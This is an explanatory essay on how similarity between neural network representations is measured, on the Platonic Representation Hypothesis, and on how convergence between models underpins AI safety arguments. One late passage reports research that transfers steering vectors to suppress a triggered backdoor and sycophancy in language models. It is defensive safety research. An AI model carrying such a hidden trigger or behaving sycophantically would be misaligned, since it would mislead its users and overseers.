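# Representation similarity between AI models as evidence in safety arguments

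## What it means for two models to represent the same thing

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its artificial neurons. The list is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. To compare two networks' representations, researchers give both the same inputs, collect the two sets of lists, and compute a *similarity score*, a single number for how alike the sets are. Networks that differ in size, design and training data often score as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this happens because models are converging on one statistical model of reality.

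Much interpretability research studies one model at a time, and its findings would be far more useful to AI safety if they carried over to other models. A high similarity score between two models seems to be a reason to expect findings about one to hold for the other, but there are many formulas for the score, and they define similarity differently.

### Two tables with no common columns

Suppose models A and B read the same $n = 1{,}000$ sentences, and the layer of interest has 2,048 neurons in model A and 4,096 in model B. Model A's representations form a table $X$ with one row per sentence and one column per neuron, and model B's form a table $Y$ with the same layout. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before comparing the tables, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs.

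The rows of the two tables correspond, since row 17 is for sentence 17 in both, but the columns don't. Neuron 5 of model A has no special relation to neuron 5 of model B, and half of model B's neurons could have no counterpart in model A. Even if the models had equal widths, the numbering of their neurons would be arbitrary, because swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Subtracting one table from the other therefore doesn't measure how similar the two models' representations are.

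The next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. Replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the product unchanged. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reject, on geometric grounds, the argument that a similarity score should therefore ignore every such change.

Every similarity score has to ignore some changes to a representation. A score is *invariant* to a change if the change doesn't affect its value. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six families of changes, three of which matter most here.

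- A *rotation* turns the whole cloud of representations. The term here also covers mirror images and renumbered neurons. All distances and angles between inputs survive.
- *Uniform scaling* multiplies every number by the same positive factor. Angles survive, and distances all grow or shrink together.
- An *invertible linear map* may stretch one direction, squeeze another and slant the result. Neither distances nor angles survive in general, though another linear map can always undo the change.

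### Variance and principal components

When a layer has only two neurons, each input can be plotted as a point, with one neuron's activity on each axis. The *variance* along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from their centre, measured along that direction. If the points form a long, slanted ellipse, the variance is largest along its long axis, which is the first *principal component*, or PC1. The second principal component is the short axis, at right angles to the first. If the variance is 9 along the long axis and 1 along the short one, the total is 10 and PC1 has a *variance fraction* of 90%. A layer with 4,096 neurons works the same way, with up to 4,096 perpendicular directions ranked by variance.

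Of the three changes, rotation turns the ellipse and scaling enlarges it, but both keep the 9-to-1 ratio of its axes. An invertible linear map can squash the ellipse into a circle, after which no direction has more variance than any other. If a straight line separated two groups of inputs before the squashing, some straight line still separates them, but the information about which direction had more variance is lost.

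Kornblith and colleagues think that this information matters. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, learns fastest along the high-variance directions of its input, so stretching the input affects training. They also found that the sizes of directions agree across networks. They coloured the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by their positions on the first two principal components of one network, then plotted them on the first two components of a second network with different random starting weights. The colours fell into a similar pattern. This is decent evidence that large directions recur, but not that they matter more than small ones to what the model goes on to do.

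### Six scores

**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In plain terms, the score adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other, and then divides so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The same number comes out if one first tabulates, within each model, the dot product of every input with every other input, and then measures how well the two tables line up. A third way to write it shows where variance comes in:

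$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

Each $u_i$ is the vector of the inputs' positions along principal component $i$, rescaled to length one, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to that component's variance. Agreement between two components is weighted in proportion to the product of their variances.

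**RSA** (representational similarity analysis) came from neuroscience, where a brain and a model have no coordinates in common. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{d_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

The researcher chooses the distance and the correlation, and these choices determine which changes to the activations affect the score. With straight-line (Euclidean) distance, rotating or scaling the activations does not change the score. Rotation can change it under a common alternative, which treats two inputs as close when their activations correlate across neurons.

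**Neighbour overlap** (mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mKNN) takes the $k$ inputs nearest to each input in each model and reports the average share that the two models have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)\big|$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) relies on a mutual nearest-neighbor score, which measures how much an input's nearest neighbors in one model overlap with its nearest neighbors in the other. The score depends only on which inputs are nearest, so it doesn't change under rotation, scaling, or any other distortion that preserves the ranking of distances from each input.

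**Canonical correlation analysis**, or CCA, finds the weighted sum of model A's neurons and the weighted sum of model B's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is the average of these correlations $\rho_i$:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv),\qquad \bar\rho=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

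$p$ is the width of the narrower layer. CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map on either side, because the weights can undo the map. A variant, **SVCCA**, first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on the rest. Discarding components removes the invariance, because stretching a representation can change which components are kept.

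**Procrustes distance** rotates one cloud onto the other as closely as possible and reports the gap that remains, so that zero means a perfect match:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over rotations, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form also works for layers of different width, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes. This distance depends on overall size. The closely related Riemannian shape distance ignores size as well as rotation. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that it amounts to the Procrustes distance between clouds of equal overall size.

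**Regression** predicts every neuron of one model from a weighted sum of the other model's neurons, and reports the share of variance that the prediction recovers:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Unlike the other scores, it has a direction. Model B may predict model A almost perfectly while model A predicts model B badly.

| Score | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform scaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map |
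|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, straight-line distances | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same components survive the cut |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only after giving both clouds unit size | no |
| Regression | yes | yes | for the predicting model only |

These scores can differ widely on the same data. For example, suppose both models have the two-neuron ellipse with variances 9 and 1. The inputs fall in exactly the same places along the long axis in both models, but their positions along the short axes are uncorrelated. Linear CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, and regression gives 0.90. The average canonical correlation is 0.50, because one direction out of two matches. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things.

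Kornblith and colleagues compared the scores by training ten image networks of identical design from different random starting weights, then checking how often each layer of one network was most similar to the same layer of another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, the better version of SVCCA 15.1%, and the average canonical correlation 1.4%. This result did much to recommend CKA, but it has two limits. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the design behind today's language models, every score did reasonably well. And a score can be excellent at matching layers but a poor measure of how much of their content agrees.

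### Same distances, same neighbours, same readable information

Two models might represent the same thing in at least three senses. They might place the inputs at the same distances from one another, perhaps after rescaling. They might agree only on which inputs are neighbours. Or the same information might be *linearly readable* in both, meaning that a weighted sum of neurons in one model can extract anything that a weighted sum can extract from the other.

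Two models can contain the same linearly readable information but differ in which inputs are nearest to each other. For example, one model might represent a large cloud of inputs in which $a$ sits at (0, 0), $b$ at (3, 0) and $c$ at (0, 1), so $c$ is nearer to $a$ than $b$ is. A second model stores everything identically except that it divides the first coordinate by ten. This moves $b$ to (0.3, 0), making it nearer to $a$ than $c$ is. A linear probe can still read the first coordinate by using a weight ten times as large. The two models are therefore identical under CCA but not under neighbour overlap.

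*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the distance-based senses by strictness. The strictest is agreement on all distances, followed by agreement on distances up to a common factor, which a perfect linear CKA score requires. Next comes agreement on the order of all distances from smallest to largest, then on each input's ranking of the others, and then on the set of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. Agreement at any level guarantees agreement at the levels below it, but not at those above. Agreement on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, is not one of these levels. The order of all distances determines the tree, but the tree and the neighbour sets do not determine each other. Linear readability is also outside the ranking. Agreement on all distances guarantees it, since the two clouds then differ by a rotation,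 but agreement on neighbours does not.

The theoretical argument by Huh and colleagues describes models that agree on all distances, which is a strict criterion. Their measurements use neighbour overlap, a much looser one, so even taken at face value they support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's headline. Shi and colleagues argue that several later disputes over the hypothesis also come from differences in criteria: one study claims only shared neighbourhoods, another claims shared spanning trees, and a third tests neighbour overlap on far larger collections of inputs. With a larger collection, the same overlap formula tests for much finer agreement. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs, but the closest 0.001% of a million.

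Shi and colleagues prove that, in a small idealised setting, training can produce two models that agree at one level but not at the next. The two models learn with different contrastive objectives, which pull related items together and push unrelated ones apart. As their data grows, they come to agree exactly on the order of all distances, and hence on every neighbour set, while their CKA settles below 1. However, several of the theoretical predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on trained networks outside the proofs' assumptions.

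### A claim with a missing part

If "the same" has several meanings, nobody can check the claim that "these models converge to the same representation" until it specifies which meaning is intended. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A *group action* here is a set of permitted transformations together with a rule for how each one changes the object under study. They hold that a claim about representations has four parts: the permitted transformations, the kind of object (a vector, a subspace, a list of neighbours), the procedure that extracts the object, and the property that the researcher asserts of it. Under every permitted transformation, the extracted object must change in step with the representation, and the asserted property must still hold.

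A *probe* is a set of weights that reads a property off a representation, and a *steering vector* is added to a representation to change the model's behaviour. Both consist of one number per neuron, and rotating the representation changes both in the same way, but stretching it changes them in opposite ways. If a model divides its first coordinate by ten, a steering vector along that coordinate must shrink tenfold to have the same effect, while the probe's weight on it must grow tenfold. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by the angle between them therefore assumes that distances and angles in the representation are meaningful.

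Yao and colleagues then apply the scheme to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which in their view specifies everything except the permitted transformations. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on which transformations are permitted.

If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map relates them, almost any two will match on a small sample. In the running example, a regression that predicts one neuron of model B from model A's 2,048 neurons has 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,000 sentences to fit. Unless the rows of $X$ are linearly dependent, some choice of weights fits perfectly, even if random numbers replace model B's activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that once a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, a score that is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value to every representation of full rank.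 Using many more inputs than neurons avoids this problem, as does testing the fitted map on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

If only rotations and shifts are allowed, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, because models with different widths, vocabularies and training objectives would have to agree on absolute distances. Most published measurements use an intermediate standard that allows rotation and uniform scaling. This standard comes from the choice of score rather than from a stated definition of convergence. Yao and colleagues add that two models may agree on one set of inputs and differ on another, so the claim also needs to specify its inputs.

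A study that reports neighbour overlap between two models describes exactly what it measured. The problem arises when someone restates that result as the models having "the same representation", and a reader then uses the restatement to conclude something about probes.

Yao and colleagues also consider the reply that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the system we have. They accept this, but say that anyone who generalises beyond that system must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. The reply has some force in safety work, because an auditor often cares about one deployed model, but it doesn't support inferences from one model to another.

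### Does any score win?

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to help choose among similarity measures by experiment. It covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Because nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, it uses six tests in which some answer seems clearly right. Two check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three use groups of models that ought to differ: those trained on correct or scrambled labels, those that could or could not rely on a planted shortcut, and those with more or less altered training data. The last checks whether layers further apart within a network score as less similar.

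No measure ranked first in all three domains. Linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. The best measure on vision was a variant of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number found in either model. CKA also didn't lead on every language test. On the shortcut test with BERT, a language model, and one sentiment dataset, CKA scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, while three neighbour-based measures tied for the best score at 0.64. A safety researcher would want to know when two models do the same task by relying on different features, as they do in this test.

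Small choices also affected the scores. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale both point clouds to unit size. On BERT models trained with correct or scrambled labels, the version without rescaling scored 0.86 and the one with rescaling scored 0.49.

These rankings come from tests on classifiers, mostly at their last hidden layer, and the largest language model in the benchmark has 1.7 billion parameters. It is an open question whether CKA would still rank first on the much larger models that safety arguments concern.

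## The case that models converge

Researchers were asking whether separately trained networks learn the same things well before Huh and colleagues proposed a reason. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several image networks and compared them neuron by neuron. They called learning "convergent" when the networks' features matched one to one, or when groups of features spanned similar low-dimensional spaces. *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which reused the method on small networks that balance a pole, reports that simple edge detectors recurred reliably across the image networks but more semantic features sometimes differed. The layer-matching results of Kornblith and colleagues strengthened the case, because a score can identify the same layer across training runs only if the runs share something. They also found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks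 trained on two different photograph collections agreed in their early layers but not in their later ones.

*Model stitching* tests for agreement by making one network work from another's representation. The researcher takes the first $k$ layers of model A, written $f_{\le k}$, and the layers of model B after layer $k$, written $g_{>k}$, and trains only a simple map $h$ to join them:

$$F(x)=g_{>k}\big(h(f_{\le k}(x))\big),\qquad h(z)=Mz+b$$

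If the combined network $F$ performs well, model B's later layers can use model A's representation once $h$ has translated it. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) combined a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise scenes. The combination still worked, more easily at early layers than at late ones. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) showed that networks trained without labels closely match networks trained with them. They described an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way.

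Later work stitched together models with less in common. Moschella and colleagues (2022) combined an English text encoder with a French decoder without training a map between them. Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected an image model to a language model with a single linear projection, which let the combined system caption pictures and answer questions about them. Because a linear projection can stretch and shear the representation, this success shows that the information the language model needs is available to it, but not that distances between inputs are the same in both models.

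### Photographs and their captions

Huh and colleagues generalised these findings into a claim that models are converging. They first compared 78 image models, using neighbour overlap with $k=10$ on 1,000 photographs of places. They also counted how many of 19 standard classification tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result in the collection. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few were scattered. This is the Anna Karenina pattern, but the models differed in more than competence. Sixty of the 78 were networks of one family (ResNets) trained with contrastive objectives, many of them on their own set of real or synthetic images, so differences in training images could account for some of the scatter.

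The better-known experiment compares image models with language models. Because the two kinds of model take different inputs, Huh and colleagues gave the image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image models were vision Transformers of several sizes, trained by classifying images, filling in hidden patches, learning from images without labels (DINOv2), or matching images with text (CLIP). Agreement on a picture is the share of its ten nearest pictures in the image model whose captions are also among the ten nearest to its caption in the language model.

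Agreement rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, and better image models also aligned better with language models. CLIP scored highest, as expected of a model trained with captions, and its score fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2 also did better on a common-sense reasoning test and on school mathematics problems. These results are the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because most of the image models were trained without text and the language models were trained without images.

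The scores are low. The highest is 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means an image model and a language model share, on average, fewer than two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

The trend also depends on how they measured it. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, kept the best match, and clipped the most extreme activations. For the language models, they averaged the activations over all the words of the caption because the last word alone gave no strong signal. They saw only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind. They then built a score that gradually changes from CKA to something close to neighbour overlap as it considers fewer neighbours, and the trend grew clearer along the way. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter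 whether two models agree on exactly how far apart an orange and Bill Gates are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the measurements on technical grounds.

### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues name three reasons why training should push models together.

The first reason to expect convergence is the number of tasks a model must do, since fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Cao and Yamins call the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a great many tasks, because the text may be a proof, a recipe or a court ruling. More training data also reduces the number of representations that are good enough.

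The second reason to expect convergence is capacity. Suppose some representation is the best possible for a shared training objective. Two small models may be unable to express it and will learn different approximations. Two large models can both get close to it, and therefore to each other.

The third pressure towards convergence is simplicity. A large model can fit the same data in more ways than a small one, including needlessly complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits. This is partly because training methods penalise large weights and partly for reasons that don't depend on any explicit penalty. Huh and colleagues suggest that the tendency grows stronger with size.

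Much of the argument rests on simplicity. Networks with different representations can compute the same function, so even if there is a single best function, convergence requires something else to select a single representation of it. Simplicity might do so, but "simple" would have to be defined precisely enough to favour one geometry over another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists as an open problem what form of complexity, if any, deep networks minimise.

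### What contrastive learners recover

Huh and colleagues give one mathematical version of the statistical model that networks are supposed to converge on. They assume an idealised world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a writer observes each event, and every event has exactly one image and one description, so no observation loses information.

A contrastive learner in this world sees pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from unrelated moments, and the learner has to tell which are which. It does so from the dot product of the two representations, which it trains to match the log odds that the pair came from nearby moments. Let $P_{\mathrm{co}}(a,b)$ be the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ together as a nearby pair, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ their overall frequencies. The best possible learner then satisfies

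$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of $a$ and $b$, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of observations. If they were independent, they would form 1% of nearby pairs. If they form 3% instead, their PMI is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and the learner places them closer together than if they were independent.

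The last step extends the argument across modalities. Images and descriptions correspond one to one with events, so two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two descriptions. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, up to a constant. The constant cancels in the distances, so every distance between events is the same for both learners, even though their training data have no observations in common.

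Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which pixel colours appear within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair, and laid the colours out so that pairs with high PMI were close together. They also laid out 20 colour words using the distances between them in two language models. All three layouts roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. The agreement is between pictures of the layouts, which were rotated and rescaled to line up, and colour is an unusually favourable case because it has only three dimensions. Still, text statistics and image statistics did lead to roughly the same arrangement.

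### Limits that Huh and colleagues state

The proof assumes that observations lose no information, but real observations do. For example, a caption can't convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two models align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. They tested part of this by having a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The longer the description, the better its representation aligned with that of the image.

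"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" restricts its claim to systems that must do many things well. A model that only predicts protein structures may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. The paper also notes that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence. Some of the agreement between models may come from the people who build them, who tend to aim for human-like performance and pick designs that suit the available chips.

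### Features matched across language models

Neighbour overlap compares how two models arrange inputs. Interpretability researchers also compare the features they extract from models, often with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

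Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the dictionaries of two language models have the same layout. The features in one dictionary have no known counterparts in the other, so they ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one whose activity correlated with it most. They then compared the two sets of feature directions with SVCCA and RSA, using features as the items where earlier studies had used inputs. If the layouts match, and the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in one dictionary, their paired features should be close together in the other. For a baseline, they randomly shuffled the pairs and recomputed the scores.

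Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several models, and within groups of related features such as those for emotions. They hope this will let researchers move steering vectors between models. They acknowledge that earlier studies found a notable share of features to be specific to one autoencoder, and they claim only that the layouts of the features correspond.

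The result describes only features that already look alike and leaves out those with no clear partner. Before scoring, the researchers removed feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and spaces, which raised the scores considerably. They also kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among the words that activated them most. The main comparisons were all within a family: two Pythia models, two pairs of Gemma models, and two versions of Llama 3. Models from one family usually have similar designs and training data, so their agreement doesn't show that a model from another developer would have the same features.

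### Shared world, shared data or shared architecture

Models might have similar representations because they represent the same world, learned from the same data, or have the same design. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about models that no one has compared yet.

If the *shared world* causes the agreement, models should agree even when they have different designs and no training data in common, as long as their data is informative enough about the same things. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes this by treating every kind of observation as generated from one hidden space, and learning a representation as inverting that process. Agreement should then rise as inputs become more informative, as it did with the longer captions. If *shared data* is the cause, agreement should rise with the overlap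 between training sets, and models should also share the errors and omissions in those sets. If *shared architecture* is the cause, agreement should be high among models with the same design and lower between models with different designs, regardless of their training data.

The comparison of images and captions favours a shared world as the explanation for convergence, but not decisively, because the models have other things in common. The language and image models are all Transformers, and photographs and text on the web both record what people found worth showing or mentioning, which isn't the same as the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the general problem, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that varies with one thing usually varies with others too, and the correlation alone can't settle which of them it represents. *The Representational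 Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but finds the Platonic reading unmotivated, arguing that a probability distribution over events isn't itself a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. That objection seems to concern wording more than substance, since Huh and colleagues speak of a representation *of* the distribution, and their PMI result describes one.

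Theory supports the idea that architecture contributes to similarity. Simon and colleagues note that in networks with random features, similarity follows from the law of large numbers: with enough features, the table of dot products between inputs approaches a fixed average that depends on the design. Two such networks would grow more alike with width without learning anything. This effect can't fully explain the similarity between trained networks, because Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. Architecture also seems to matter less than one might expect in image generators. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, though this evidence concerns outputs, not representations.

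Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and used CKA to measure how similar their representations were. In one set of experiments, both networks learned the same task, and the share of training examples they had in common ranged from none to all. As that share increased, the fitted score rose from 0.45 to 0.57 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and from 0.80 to 0.87 for small language models trained on Shakespeare. Shared examples therefore add to the similarity, but most of it is there without them. These results don't show what causes the rest, because even the separate training sets came from the same collection and the two networks in each pair had the same design.

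Another experiment trained networks on the same images but varied their tasks. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, the fitted CKA on such images was about 0.01. It was about 0.33 when the tasks had one attribute in common, and about 0.65 when both networks had to name the shape, digit and colour together. By this measure, two networks with the same design and training images can represent those images in almost entirely different ways if their tasks are narrow and different. This fits what Huh and colleagues say about special-purpose systems. It is weaker support for the idea that overlap between tasks causes similarity, because the tasks also became harder as the overlap increased, from about ten classes to 800. The contravariance principle predicts that harder tasks alone would make networks more alike.

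When Li, Vu and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes that two networks shared, the score on CIFAR-100 test images fell. Across all the experiments, the score tracked overlap most closely when both data and tasks overlapped. The mutual information between overlap and score was then 0.75, compared with 0.57 for tasks alone and 0.36 for data alone. These figures come from different datasets and measure how closely the score tracks overlap, not how large the effect is.

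Large language models overlap in all of these respects. Li, Vu and colleagues point out that the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. Most are also Transformers that predict the next word. All three explanations predict that such models will agree, so their agreement isn't evidence for one explanation over another. A better test would compare capable models with different designs and separately collected data, but Li, Vu and colleagues tested only small models and never compared models with different architectures.

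Simon and colleagues have reason to welcome convergence, since they argue that a general theory of deep learning is on its way and such a theory is easier to build if different networks behave alike. But they are cautious about it. They see a trend towards similarity "emerging", but write that the range of settings in which it appears, and its extent, "are not fully known", and that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. Their ten open problems for the field include determining in what sense differently trained large models learn similar representations. They say a precise answer would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model applies to many others, but they don't yet know which measure it should use or which groups of models it would cover.

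## How convergence is used in safety arguments

Four arguments in AI safety take convergence between models as a premise. Interpretability researchers use it to justify studying one network at a time, and a policy proposal relies on it so that outsiders can study closed models by examining small open ones. It also underlies the hope of finding human values inside a trained model and the prediction that larger models will make fewer errors. The sources don't set out these arguments as lists of premises, so the numbered versions are reconstructions.

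### Interpretability findings that carry over

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took apart InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found *features*, meaning neurons or directions in a layer that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. They also traced *circuits*, the weighted connections that build one feature out of earlier ones. A curve detector, for example, has positive weights laid out in the shape of a curve, so at each point along the curve it looks for a simpler detector with the matching orientation. Their third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The argument that rests on it goes like this:

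1. Networks with similar training form the same features and connect them into the same circuits.
2. A feature or circuit that recurs does the same job in each network.
3. Researchers have worked out what certain features and circuits do in one network.
4. *Conclusion:* they have thereby learned something about other networks, including some that nobody has examined.

Olah and colleagues compare their work to cell biology to explain why universality matters. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, nobody would study cells in general, and biologists would concentrate on a few important species. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every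 year. The truth might also lie in between, with some lessons transferring and others not.

*Zoom In* describes its evidence as anecdotal. The evidence is mainly two low-level features, curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, found in four image networks of different design. Some low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues say that better evidence would first show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation isn't enough because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures but differ in important ways.

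Later work has mostly found more correlations in activity. Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta neurons" of Dravid and colleagues (2023), which respond to the same patterns across a range of image models. Lan and colleagues found matching feature pairs in language models. Both results extend the first premise to more features and models, but matching features by activity doesn't test whether the weights match, so the results provide little evidence for the part of the premise about circuits.

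There is also a selection effect, because people notice the features that look alike in two networks, starting with edges and curves. Anyone who wanted to encode photographs efficiently would probably arrive at edge detectors from first principles, so it isn't surprising that many networks learn them. Their recurrence is weak evidence about high-level features, such as one for deception, where no such optimal solution is known. Some of what InceptionV1 learned also looks accidental. It has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and there is no obvious reason for another network to do the same.

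A defender of universality can answer that the mixing only saves space. A network can store more features than it has neurons as long as the features that share neurons rarely occur together, which Olah and colleagues call *superposition*. The features could still be universal, and better tools might separate them. I think this answer works better for features than for circuits. If two networks combine the same features in different ways, the weights between their neurons will also differ, and a researcher would have to separate the features in both networks before comparing any circuit.

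### Small models as public stand-ins

Most people who study the internals of AI models cannot access the internals of the largest commercial models. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a legal requirement that any laboratory releasing a frontier model also release a small "analog" of it within one to three months, with open weights and a permissive licence. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters. The laboratory would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then *distil* the large model into it, which means training the small model to imitate the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about \$93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the budget for training the frontier model.

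1. As models grow, their representations become more alike and their capabilities change smoothly.
2. An intervention that works in a small model therefore has a counterpart in a large one, and a simple map can find it.
3. An analog is similar enough to its frontier model for this to hold between the two.
4. *Conclusion:* outsiders who work only on the analog can develop safety methods that work on the frontier model.

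Upadhyay and colleagues say that the policy's effectiveness depends on interventions transferring "reliably", and they support this mainly with two studies of steering vectors. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), whose first author also co-wrote the position paper, started with a model of half a billion parameters that contained a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. A steering vector nearly eliminated the behaviour. They then used a small learned network to transfer the vector to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to another, of a different design, with 3 billion. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the result from a vector built in the larger model itself. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, the transferred vectors usually performed within 5–10% of vectors built in the receiving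 model.

The other study, by Lee and colleagues (2025), looked at the vectors that models assign to individual tokens, the word fragments they read and write. The layout of these vectors is nearly the same in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with correlations above 0.9. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map on 100,000 random tokens and used it to move seven steering directions from Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters into the 8-billion version, where they had the same effects as that model's own directions at each strength. Each experiment in the two studies used less than about \$80 of computing time, so they are cheap to repeat.

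These results are encouraging, and they test transfer directly instead of inferring it from a similarity score. But they don't cover size gaps as large as those under the mandate. In every steering transfer that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the small model has at least an eighth as many parameters as the large one. Under the mandate, it would have at most a twentieth and possibly only a two-hundredth. The largest model to receive a transferred steering vector had 8 billion parameters, but Upadhyay and colleagues expect an intervention found at 1 billion to keep working at 70 or even 700 billion.

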